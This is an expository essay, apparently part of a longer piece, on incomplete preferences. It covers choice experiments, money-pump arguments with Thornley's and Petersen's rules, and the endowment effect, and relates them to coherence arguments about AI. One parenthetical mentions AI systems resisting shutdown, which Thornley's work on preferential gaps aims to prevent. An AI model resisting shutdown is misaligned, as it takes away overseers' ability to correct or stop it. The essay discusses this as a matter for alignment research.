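Most experiments on choice require people to pick one of two options. If the woman in Thornley's example picks the egg, an observer learns only that she doesn't prefer the album. She may prefer the egg, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap and pick arbitrarily. Asking her again doesn't settle which, because if she switches to the album, she could have a gap, be indifferent, or have made a mistake.

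An observer who counts every pick as a preference will also find contradictions that aren't there. A person might pick the egg over the album on Monday and the album over the egg with a dollar on Tuesday, while always preferring the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. These choices form a cycle, although she never acted against a preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result about AI systems that learn what people want from forced comparisons. Such a system will treat a person as irrational if she has to choose between options she cannot compare, because she may choose differently each time.

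To test for incomplete preferences, experimenters have let people avoid choosing between options. But people with complete preferences may also avoid choosing, because they find thinking tiring, enjoy leaving things to chance, or hope to learn more later.

### Paying to postpone

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, ran a version of the small-improvement test. Participants could choose immediately between a lottery and a sum of cash, both slightly improved, or wait a week and choose between the original versions. Someone indifferent between the lottery and the cash should take one of the improved options. Many participants chose to wait, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". But people may also give up the improvement because they expect their tastes to change during the week.

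In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed students in St Andrews every combination of two or more headsets from a set of five, 26 menus in all. One group had to choose from each menu. The other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". The experimenters then drew one menu for each participant, who had to choose from it, and one participant in four won the chosen headset. A winner who had postponed on that menu paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other. Someone who is indifferent between the best headsets on a menu has no reason to pay to postpone, because any of them will do.

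Of the people who could postpone, 35% did so at least once, and those who did typically postponed on nearly half the menus. In the first experiment, people could try the headsets on before making their final choice, so they might have been paying for information. In the second experiment, people couldn't try the headsets on, and they postponed about as often.

When people could postpone choosing, the choices they did make were more consistent. Among them, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. However, people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have been consistent by chance on the same menus, which leaves 61% against 57%. A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that indecision matters. Among people who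 had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the least decisive third. Among those who could postpone, the figures were 72% and 78%.

People may have postponed choosing to avoid effort. Only one of the 26 menus counted, so anyone who postponed on all of them had to think about just one. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed when the menu contained a single headset, which left them nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, though the results hold with them included. In another experiment, which used lotteries, being free to postpone made no overall difference to how consistently people chose.

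### Leaving it to chance

Another method lets people leave a choice to chance. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered students bets on two urns. One held red and black balls in known proportions and the other in unknown proportions, and drawing a ball of the right colour won €15. Each student faced 21 choices, over which the number of winning balls in the known urn fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five. For each choice, she could pick an urn or let chance pick. Someone who treats the unknown urn as equivalent to, say, a 42% chance of winning should prefer the known urn when it offers better odds than that and the unknown urn when it doesn't. At most one of the 21 choices can match her figure exactly, so she has a reason to randomise at most once.

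Cettolin and Riedl analysed the answers of 35 participants, 48% of whom randomised more than once, usually in neighbouring rows. To test whether this was just carelessness about small differences, they replaced the unknown urn with a certain €7.50, and only 10% of a new group randomised more than once. They also raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20. If a person thinks that urn's chance of winning is somewhere between 33% and 47%, the larger prize should move her indecision to rows where the known urn is more favourable. The randomising did shift in that direction, which carelessness would not explain. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of the study, also rules out distorted perception of probabilities as the cause.

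But some people may simply like randomising. In a follow-up that Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, Cettolin and Riedl charged a small fee to randomise. About half of the people who had repeatedly randomised would never pay. This is consistent with incomplete preferences, since someone who cannot rank two bets need not think a coin toss is better than either. About a third always paid, which suggests that they valued the coin toss itself.

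Such people can have complete preferences, since mixing two uncertain bets is a way of hedging, which a cautious person may like. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports a test that allows for this. The participants, 218 students in Toronto, saw pairs of shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. For each of the two possible bets, a participant stated the known chance of winning that she considered equally good, either as a number or as a range. The experimenters then drew a lottery with a known chance of winning. If that chance fell inside her range, a coin toss decided whether she got the bet or the lottery.

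Suppose she gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. By including 55%, she accepts a coin toss between the bet on the left-hand shape and a 55% lottery, when she could have had the lottery outright. If her preferences are complete, she must find the coin toss at least as good as the lottery. The same goes for the right-hand shape. A person who likes hedging should then find an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as good as the 55% lottery too. But exactly one of the shapes is larger, so the two bets together cancel the uncertainty, and the mixture wins with a chance of

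0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.5%.

If her preferences were complete, she would have to find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, which nobody who wants the money does. Incomplete preferences avoid this contradiction. She accepts each coin toss because she cannot rank the bet against the lottery, so her acceptance doesn't imply that she finds the toss at least as good.

Participants gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, or about one round in six overall, their answers did not fit even this permissive model of complete preferences. Many of the violations were too large to be slips, and people who had done well on a quiz about the rules produced them too. Participants also spent longer adjusting their answers in these rounds, so they don't seem to have been avoiding effort. However, answers in 53% of all rounds fitted ordinary expected utility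 maximisation exactly.

One comparison in the study separates gaps from ties. Participants saw two squares, and in another round two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. They identified the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. But half of them gave each square exactly a 50% chance of being the larger, while only 18% did so for the rectangles and 54% gave a range for them instead. Because judging a rectangle involves two lengths rather than one, this result suggests that gaps become more common when options differ in more than one respect.

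### How common gaps are

Everyone in Halevy and colleagues' experiment wanted the same prize, so it tested only for uncertain beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for uncertain tastes as well. They asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally, or answer that they did not know. An algorithm then used their rankings to choose a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. It ignored every "don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when a ranking might lead the algorithm to choose the wrong gamble for them.

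Of these participants, 39% reported a gap at least once, but gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. People seemed to distinguish a gap from a tie. When both gambles were the same, 93% called them equal and fewer than 1% said they did not know. When the experimenters told new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still reported a gap, so most of the indecision seems to come from people's attitudes to risk. Halevy and colleagues object that the method does not strictly reward honest answers and gives people no way to ask for a coin toss.

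The same participants also answered every question without the option of abstaining, and they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated. If every reversal reflects a hidden gap, 98% of people have incomplete preferences. In support of this reading, Nielsen and Rigotti found that people tended to reverse themselves on the questions where others more often said they did not know, with correlations of about 0.8. But people also make more mistakes on hard questions, so the 98% is best read as an upper limit. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably reflect people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles.

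*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment with ordinary goods in which 138 people could choose several items from each of 50 menus, so they could show directly which items they ranked equally. Most came close to maximising a utility function, typically one with more than three ties. Some of what looks like indecision when people may choose only one item is therefore probably indifference.

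More complicated choices may produce many more gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the prizes or wrote them as formulas, the share of people reporting a gap rose from 39% to 76%, though a hidden prize makes a choice hard for a different reason than conflicting values do. Moral choices are closer to Thornley's example. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes an interview in which a participant had to decide whether a kidney should go to a patient with a dependent, who would live 10 more years, or to one without dependents, who would live 20. The participant worried about a child losing a parent and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The paper interprets this as a conflict with no clear answer. But a person can lose sleep over a choice and still have a definite preference, and nobody applied the small-improvement test by giving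 one of the patients an extra month of life.

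## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

If an exploiter could drain money from anyone with a preferential gap, competition or self-repair might eventually remove gaps from capable systems. Ruth Chang described a money pump of this kind in 1997. Suppose the woman in Thornley's example has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers her the album in exchange for both. If she accepts, he then offers to trade her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. She has a gap between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so neither trade goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she ends up with the egg and has lost a dollar. In symbols, she prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them, and she trades A for B and then B for A−.

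### A permitted loss and a forced one

Unlike the recruit with circular preferences, who wanted every trade she made, the woman with the egg can refuse the first swap, or make it and then keep the album, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the victim to go along at every step, so this one is not forcing. He concedes that it is a poor scheme for the trader, who may just end up swapping an album for an egg and a dollar.

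Gustafsson's stronger version, the Precaution Money Pump, exploits her uncertainty about what she will pick later. Suppose she holds the egg and $2, and her gap is wide enough that a couple of dollars on either side makes no difference. The trader will make four offers in order, ending the meeting as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg and the other dollar.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
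3. Swap the egg and $2 for the album and $1.
4. Swap the egg and $2 for the album alone.

If she refuses all four offers, she loses nothing. But she reasons backwards from the last offer, where she has no preference and might end up with the album alone. Accepting the third offer would guarantee her the album and $1, which is better, and refusing it can't lead to anything she prefers to that. So she would accept it. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg alone and the album with $1. She has no preference there either, so she might pay the $2 and end up with the egg alone. Accepting the first offer guarantees her the egg and $1, which is better than the egg alone, and refusing it can't lead to anything she prefers to that. So she accepts, and pays $1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

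The argument depends on her being cautious at the first and third offers. Gustafsson defends this caution by returning to the simpler pump. Giving up the egg and the dollar and then taking the egg alone is irrational as a sequence, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. He argues that the later choice can't be, because by then she can no longer get the egg and dollar and is only picking between two things she doesn't rank. So the first swap was irrational, even if she goes on to keep the album, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what actually happens afterwards.

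This reasoning assumes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. He regards the dollar she gave up as a sunk cost. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the same principle as a critical assumption of his money pumps, including those aimed at agents who look ahead. Even if the principle is a sound one for rational choice, a forecast about AI also has to assume that capable systems will ignore their own past choices, and a system with a memory doesn't have to ignore them.

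### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposed that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After the woman trades the egg and the dollar for the album, this rule prevents her from taking the egg alone, so she keeps the album.

The rule also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. By the second offer, she has turned down the egg and $1, so she won't take the egg alone. By the fourth, she has turned down the album and $1, so she won't take the album alone. So if she refuses the first offer, she ends up with either the egg and $2 or the album and $1. The egg and $2 is better than what she would get by paying, and the album and $1 is no worse, so she has no reason to pay.

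Thornley argued that following this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose it can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C, where B is worse than A. If it moves on, the rule tells it to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. By transitivity, B and C would then both be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences.

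If the agent lacks foresight, the rule can forbid every available option. Suppose the woman gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, the album burns, and the trader then offers her either the egg alone or a dollar. If both are worse than what she turned down, the rule forbids both. Thornley answers that such losses come from ignorance and don't reveal a defect in her preferences. An agent with complete preferences can also regret a choice when it learns more.

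### Whether the rule fills in the gaps

Once the woman has given up the egg and the dollar, she will always refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. An observer might conclude that she now prefers the album. If a preference is just a reliable disposition to choose, the observer is right, and the rule has protected her by filling one of the gaps in her preferences.

Thornley accepts part of this objection. He says an agent's preferences become complete in effect once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something better than one of the two. That could take a very long time or never happen. Until then, the small-improvement test can still reveal a gap. For example, the woman might pick the egg over the album, later swap it for the album, and then refuse to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. The rule would not require her to refuse, because the egg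 with a dollar is not worse than anything she had turned down.

A more general version of the rule grew out of work by the philosopher Richard Bradley. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, asks what someone with incomplete preferences may choose from a set of options. Requiring an option at least as good as all the others is too strict, because where there is a gap, no option may qualify. The usual alternative, maximality, allows any option that is not worse than another. Bradley thinks this is slightly too lenient, and illustrates the difference with a teacher who has only rough scores for three students:

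| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as a draw. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and they draw in English. Bob and Carol each win one subject, so she ranks them equally. Ann and Carol draw in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Maximality allows a single prize to go to Ann or Carol. Bradley's rule, strong maximality, first eliminates Bob, because Ann is better, and then Carol, because she ranks equally with someone already eliminated, which leaves only Ann. The two rules agree when preferences are transitive, but the teacher's are not.

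Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, adapts this rule to sequences of choices and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent finds the plans that strong maximality allows. If several remain, it discards any plan that was less choiceworthy than another remaining plan at an earlier point. When the woman holds the album and could swap it for the egg alone, strong maximality allows her to keep it or swap it. But at the start, the plan to finish with the egg alone was unacceptable because she could have kept both the egg and the dollar, whereas the plan to finish with the album was acceptable. So she keeps the album. The second step only selects among plans that the first step allows, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less.

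Petersen holds this rule to a stricter standard than protection from forcing pumps. The agent must never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, an agent that follows the rule meets this standard, whether it makes a new plan at every step or works backwards from the last choice. Under uncertainty, an agent that makes new plans as it goes also meets the standard, provided that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards meets it without this condition. The proofs do not require transitive preferences, only a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better.

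These results contradict the first premise of the coherence argument as its defenders usually state it. An agent can lack a utility function and still avoid every dominated strategy in the situations Petersen covers.

### How far the gaps close

An agent that avoids dominated strategies might still come to act as if its preferences were complete, a process Petersen calls "trammelling". Petersen and Eric Chen argue that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows what choices it may face. They imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it preferred the hay. It picked one of two acceptable plans and is carrying it out.

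The argument doesn't apply when an agent faces choices it had never considered. Suppose the woman swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, expecting no more offers, and the trader then offers her the egg alone. An extended version of the rule tells her to keep the album, even though she didn't have this choice in mind when she made the first swap, so a gap has closed in practice. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the unexpected choices involve only outcomes that the agent already knew it could get. If new outcomes appear, some gaps may close, but others can remain. Suppose an agent ranks trips to the same city by price and can never compare trips to different cities. If three cities are available, its choice among the cheapest trips to each will remain arbitrary, however many offers it has faced.

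That limit assumes that comparability is transitive, so that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. The woman's preferences don't meet this condition. She can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and she would take the egg plus a million dollars over the album, but she can't compare the egg with the album. The small-improvement test looks for gaps like this one, which enough money can overcome, and Petersen's limit doesn't cover them. A weaker result still covers them. When the agent can't compare its options with each other, and none of them is worse than anything it could have had, its choice among them remains arbitrary.

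John Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks one plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Nobody can say beforehand which preferences those will be, but the completion still happens, all at the first step. Anyone who wants to know what the system will do cares about what it chooses, and the other plans it might have chosen make no difference. (The point matters to both sides because Thornley hopes to use gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.)

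Petersen replied with an example in which an agent makes a single choice between A, an improved version A+, and B. The agent may take B. If it preferred B to A+, it would take B again when offered the same choice, but it may well take A+ instead. Wentworth and Petersen are each right about some predictions. Wentworth's description fits a system that makes one long run of connected choices, since an observer who has seen the early choices can often model the rest with a single utility function. It doesn't fit a program that starts afresh a thousand times from the same position, because different runs will follow different plans and no one utility function with a strict ranking will fit them all. Indifference won't explain the variation either, if the variation persists after a small improvement to one of the options.

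Avoiding waste can also make an agent consistently choose one option over another without preferring it. Suppose the woman starts with the egg alone and can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If she made only trades she preferred, she would keep the egg and miss the chance to gain a dollar. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, she always swaps the egg for the album, although she has no preference between them. She may then keep the album or swap it for the egg and the dollar. Someone who saw only the first swap would wrongly conclude that she preferred the album.

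### Two boxes and a coin

Gaps cause a different difficulty when an agent must choose under risk. In a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare discussed in 2010, known as opaque sweetening, a coin decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The woman doesn't know how the coin landed:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
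| Right box | Album | Egg |

It seems obvious that she should take the left box, because each box gives her an even chance of the egg or the album and the left one adds a dollar. This reasoning follows stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that gives you the same chances of better outcomes. But if the coin landed heads, she has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album, and if it landed tails, she has no preference between the album with a dollar and the egg. She therefore knows that she would not prefer the left box if she looked inside both. Under a principle called statewise maximality, this means she is allowed not to prefer it now.

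Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for taking the left box. They deny that she may adopt the attitude she would have with full information. For example, if one ticket wins a dollar on heads and another wins a dollar on tails, she should be indifferent between them before the coin lands, even though she will prefer one of them afterwards.

They also argue that looking only at her overall preference in each case ignores the reasons behind it. Suppose one box contains a career in law and the other a career in poetry. Law pays $50,000 more, poetry is more fulfilling, and the left box again adds a dollar. The boxes are equal on fulfilment, because each has the same chance of containing poetry. The left box pays $50,001 more than the right if it contains law and $49,999 less if it contains poetry. So pay favours the left box overall, and nothing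 favours the right.

Their main argument tries to show that she shouldn't care which side of the coin goes with the egg and which with the album. They assume that preferences are transitive and that she can ignore any circumstance in which two gambles give the same outcome, a principle closely related to the independence axiom. They also assume that she is indifferent to swapping two equally likely outcomes when one is at least as good as the other in every respect. The egg and nothing are such a pair, and so are the album and nothing. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely events:

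| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| 3 | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| 4 | Album | Egg | Nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping the outcomes of two events, one of which gives her nothing and the other the egg or the album. She is therefore indifferent between neighbouring gambles, and so between gambles 1 and 4. Those two gambles have the same outcome in event 3, so if she ignores that event, she must be indifferent to swapping the egg and the album between the other two events. The left box without its dollar would therefore be as good to her as the right box, and the dollar makes the left box better.

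Several utility functions can together represent incomplete preferences, and in this case they all give the same answer. Suppose one function gives the egg 10 and the album 20, another reverses the numbers, and a dollar adds 1. The left box then has an expected utility of 16 on both functions, and the right box has 15. But this calculation assumes that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, and defenders of statewise maximality deny that.

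A practical argument for the left box is that the losses from choosing the right one add up. Someone who chose the right box a thousand times would probably end up with about as many eggs and albums as someone who always chose the left, and $1,000 less. An agent can avoid this loss while its preferences between the egg and the album remain incomplete, but it must have preferences between some gambles even where it has none between their possible outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson describe a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might have no preference between the first package and either of the others, and still prefer it to the gamble, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. An agent that often acts under uncertainty may therefore look more like an expected utility maximiser than its preferences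 between guaranteed outcomes would suggest.

### Possible agents and likely ones

Some defenders of the theory accept that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, but reply that there is always an equally capable and usually simpler agent with complete preferences. For the traveller with two utility functions, we can build one by averaging her utilities. Her utilities for Bangkok, 0.6 and 0.9, average to 0.75, which is the utility Bangkok has for the earlier traveller with complete preferences. The earlier traveller has all the same preferences as the one with two utility functions, and also ranks the tickets that one can't. She needs only one number for Bangkok, and can avoid money pumps without remembering what she has turned down.

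This is a good reason to expect that a designer who wants a capable agent, and has no use for gaps, will give it complete preferences. It is weaker evidence about what training or evolution would produce. If a rule like Petersen's already prevents an agent from wasting anything it values, the only disadvantage of its gaps is the memory and planning that the rule needs. The agent would also have no reason to become its simpler counterpart, since by its own preferences the change would gain it nothing that better planning could not. Omohundro's self-improving system repairs its preferences because they lead to losses, but this agent's gaps would not lead to any.

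Selection from outside could still favour the counterpart with complete preferences if memory takes a lot of resources, if the agent often meets choices it did not foresee, or if its trainers reward it according to a single score. A single score sets exchange rates between the things that affect it, so an agent that does not act on those rates will score lower. But if the score leaves the rate between two goods open, as it would if an egg and an album earned the same reward only roughly and on average, the pressure to settle on a rate is weak. The money pump cannot create that pressure, because an agent with a memory can escape it while giving up little.

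## Preferences that depend on history, and what counts as an outcome

An agent that follows Thornley's rule may refuse a trade today because of something it turned down last week. Many people's preferences also depend on how they reached their present situation, although they don't follow such a rule.

John Wentworth gives an example in *Why Subagents?* (2019). A traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. No utility function over cities can represent her preferences, because it would have to assign New York both a higher and a lower value than Boston.

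### Splitting New York in two

Wentworth removes the contradiction by counting New York as two outcomes, which lets the traveller's preferences form a consistent ordering. New York reached from Washington can be given a utility of 2, Boston a utility of 1, and New York reached from Philadelphia a utility of 0. She then goes to New York when she leaves Washington and to Boston when she leaves Philadelphia.

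The two New Yorks are the same place on a map, but they differ in a hidden state, an internal variable that affects her choices and that a list of cities leaves out. It might be how tired she is, or which friends she has already seen. In a market, the hidden state is the division of wealth among the traders. Wentworth's general method is to split any state in which the system's later preferences depend on how it got there, and to keep splitting until they no longer do. This works even if nobody knows what the hidden variable is.

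The new ordering ranks New York reached from Washington above New York reached from Philadelphia, but no choice could reveal that preference, because someone in New York cannot change where she came from. Wentworth therefore holds that the traveller has no preference between the two. The ranking depends entirely on Boston. If we split Boston in the same way, we get two separate pairs of outcomes and no evidence about how one pair compares with the other.

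Splitting outcomes by history also makes the theory less informative. Someone who has watched the traveller arrive from Washington a hundred times has learned nothing about what she will do when she arrives from Philadelphia. If her preferences depended on her last five stops, and each could be any of four places, New York would need 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, each with its own utility.

### Mugs and chocolate bars

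Another of Wentworth's examples is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza when she has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when she has mushroom, so she never swaps one for the other. People behaved much like this in an experiment by Knetsch (1989), *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*. He gave each student in one class a coffee mug and had them fill in a short questionnaire. They could then swap the mug for a chocolate bar by holding up a piece of coloured paper. A second class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and a third chose between the two.

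| Starting position | Students | Chose the mug | Chose the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned a mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Owned a chocolate bar | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Owned neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If owning an item made no difference, about the same share of each class should have ended up with a mug. Each student made only one choice, so no student's choices were inconsistent. But if the classes had similar tastes, at least 79% of the students (89% minus 10%) would have kept whichever item they received. For those students, a utility function over mugs and chocolate bars can at best assign the two items equal utility.

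A tie in preference would not explain the result of Knetsch's second test, which measured the difference in money. He gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars and asked for the lowest sum they would accept for them. He gave 39 others two dollars and asked how many bars they would want in return. On average, the students who owned the chocolate valued a bar at $1.83, and those who owned the money valued it at $0.90. Before the real trades, Knetsch used a practice ticket worth $2.50 to check that the students understood the payment rule, and he ended the session for any group in which more than a quarter answered incorrectly.

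Economists call this pattern the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, found that it persisted in markets where people had a chance to learn. They gave mugs to half the participants and let owners and non-owners trade. Because the mugs were given out at random, about half of them should have changed hands, but far fewer did.

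History can also affect what people will pay for things they have never owned. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment in which business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. Those with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

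Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness", because chance had set the first price and the others were ordered sensibly around it. A single utility function might fit everything one student said that day, but a quite different function would have fitted her answers if her number had been higher. Consistency within one session is therefore poor evidence that a person had a stable scale of value beforehand. The size of the effect is in doubt, however, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure with common goods in 2012 and found only very weak effects, and none when people valued simple lotteries.

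### When the effect disappears

The endowment effect has also met serious challenges. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that people may state odd prices because they misunderstand the unusual way experimenters ask for them. With thorough training, paid practice and anonymous answers, they found no gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs. Two years later they tested swaps like Knetsch's, where a student may take a gift as a hint that it is the better item, or feel awkward about handing it back in front of the class. When Plott and Zeiler changed the procedure to remove these influences, people swapped as often as standard theory predicts. The reluctance to swap returned when they restored the usual procedure.

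Other economists got mixed results when they checked the finding about prices. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden confirmed in 2011 that the gap vanished for mugs under Plott and Zeiler's procedure, but found it remained for lotteries. Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler repeated the procedure in 2015 and found a gap for mugs as well.

Trading experience also affects people's willingness to part with what they own. In 2003 John List described an experiment at a sports card show in which he gave people one of two pieces of memorabilia and offered to swap it for the other. Professional dealers swapped about 45% of the time, close to the half that standard theory predicts, but ordinary visitors swapped only about 23% of the time. This may be because people who are happy to part with things become dealers. But Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard reported in 2010 that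 after they forced people to give things away in a series of exchanges, those people no longer showed any reluctance in a later test. They attribute the reluctance to inexperienced people's uncertainty about the process of trading.

The behaviour of the dealers in List's study fits Bales's expectation that agents become coherent mainly in situations they meet often and where mistakes have serious consequences. It also limits what we can infer from Knetsch's classroom experiment, because a model in which everyone overvalues what they own would wrongly predict how the dealers at the card show trade.

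But even on Plott and Zeiler's explanations, a student who keeps the mug out of politeness makes a choice that depends on how she came to have it. Choices like hers fit a utility function over richer outcomes, such as having chocolate and having seemed rude, but not one over mugs and chocolate bars alone. So whether Knetsch's students violated expected utility theory depends partly on how we describe what they were choosing.

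### Losses and gaps

Psychologists usually explain the endowment effect by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose a student rates the chocolate at 6 and the mug at 5, and counts anything she gives up double. If she owns the mug and swaps, she gains 6 and loses 10. If she owns the chocolate and swaps, she gains 5 and loses 12. So she keeps whichever she has, although she would choose the chocolate if she owned neither.

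She might also keep what she has because she cannot rank the two items. In 2005 the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok published a model in which a person judges options by several criteria and gives up what she owns only for something that is better on all of them. If the mug is more useful and the chocolate more enjoyable, she keeps whichever one she has. When she owns nothing, or when several options beat what she owns, she combines the criteria into a single score and picks the option with the highest score. In this model, her reluctance to trade reflects a preferential gap, which she settles by keeping what she owns.

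Both models fit all three rows of Knetsch's table. They differ on how a person chooses between two new options after losing something she had. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, the old possession affects her choice only while she can still keep it, whereas with loss aversion it can still affect her choice after she loses it, because she compares the new options with it.

In 1991, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a training job was ending and that they had to choose between two others. One offered little contact with colleagues and a 20-minute journey, the other more company and an hour's journey. About 70% chose the shorter journey when the old job had been lonely but ten minutes away, compared with only about a third when it had been sociable but 80 minutes away. People seemed to avoid losing whatever had been good about the old job, as loss aversion predicts. The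 jobs were imaginary, so the same test with real goods would be stronger evidence.

A theory of loss aversion must also specify what counts as a loss. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people measure losses against what they expected to have. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested this with mugs and pens, varying only how likely participants were to end up owning each. They found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) reports market experiments in which participants could be forced at random to exchange their items. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a participant who faces a high chance of a forced exchange should not expect to keep her item, and so should be more willing to part with it. The results went against this prediction too. Loss aversion may still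 be correct if people measure losses against what they currently hold, but then a utility function must include the current holding in every outcome.

### A utility function for any behaviour

If we can split New York and distinguish a mug someone already owned from one she got in a swap, we can keep making finer distinctions until each outcome is a complete history of the world. In 2018 Rohin Shah used this freedom to argue that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any system and write down what it would do after every possible history h. Then define

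U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps, the system scores 10 out of 10. Any other behaviour would score less, so the system maximises the total. The same construction works for a robot that twitches at random. It also works for the recruit who paid three bribes, $60 in total, to end up with her original contract, since the function gives its highest score to paying them.

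The same reply answers the money pump argument. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes in *Consequentialism and corrigibility* a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. He is wasting money if he cares about which pizza he eats, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. In Grace's more ordinary example, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not tricked her, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

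Expected utility theory makes definite predictions when outcomes are narrow, like "a mug" and "a chocolate bar", but many of those predictions are false. If outcomes are whole histories, no choice can contradict the theory, so it predicts nothing. In Knetsch's experiment, 89% of people who started with a mug ended up with one, compared with 10% of those who started with chocolate. The theory fits this result if outcomes include "a mug that I already owned", but it would have fitted the reverse result equally well.

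Shah used the construction to argue that coherence does not imply having goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Making that connection requires limiting the descriptions of outcomes that a utility function may use.

### Distinctions that matter to the chooser

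The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit of this kind in 1991. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless we distinguish staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

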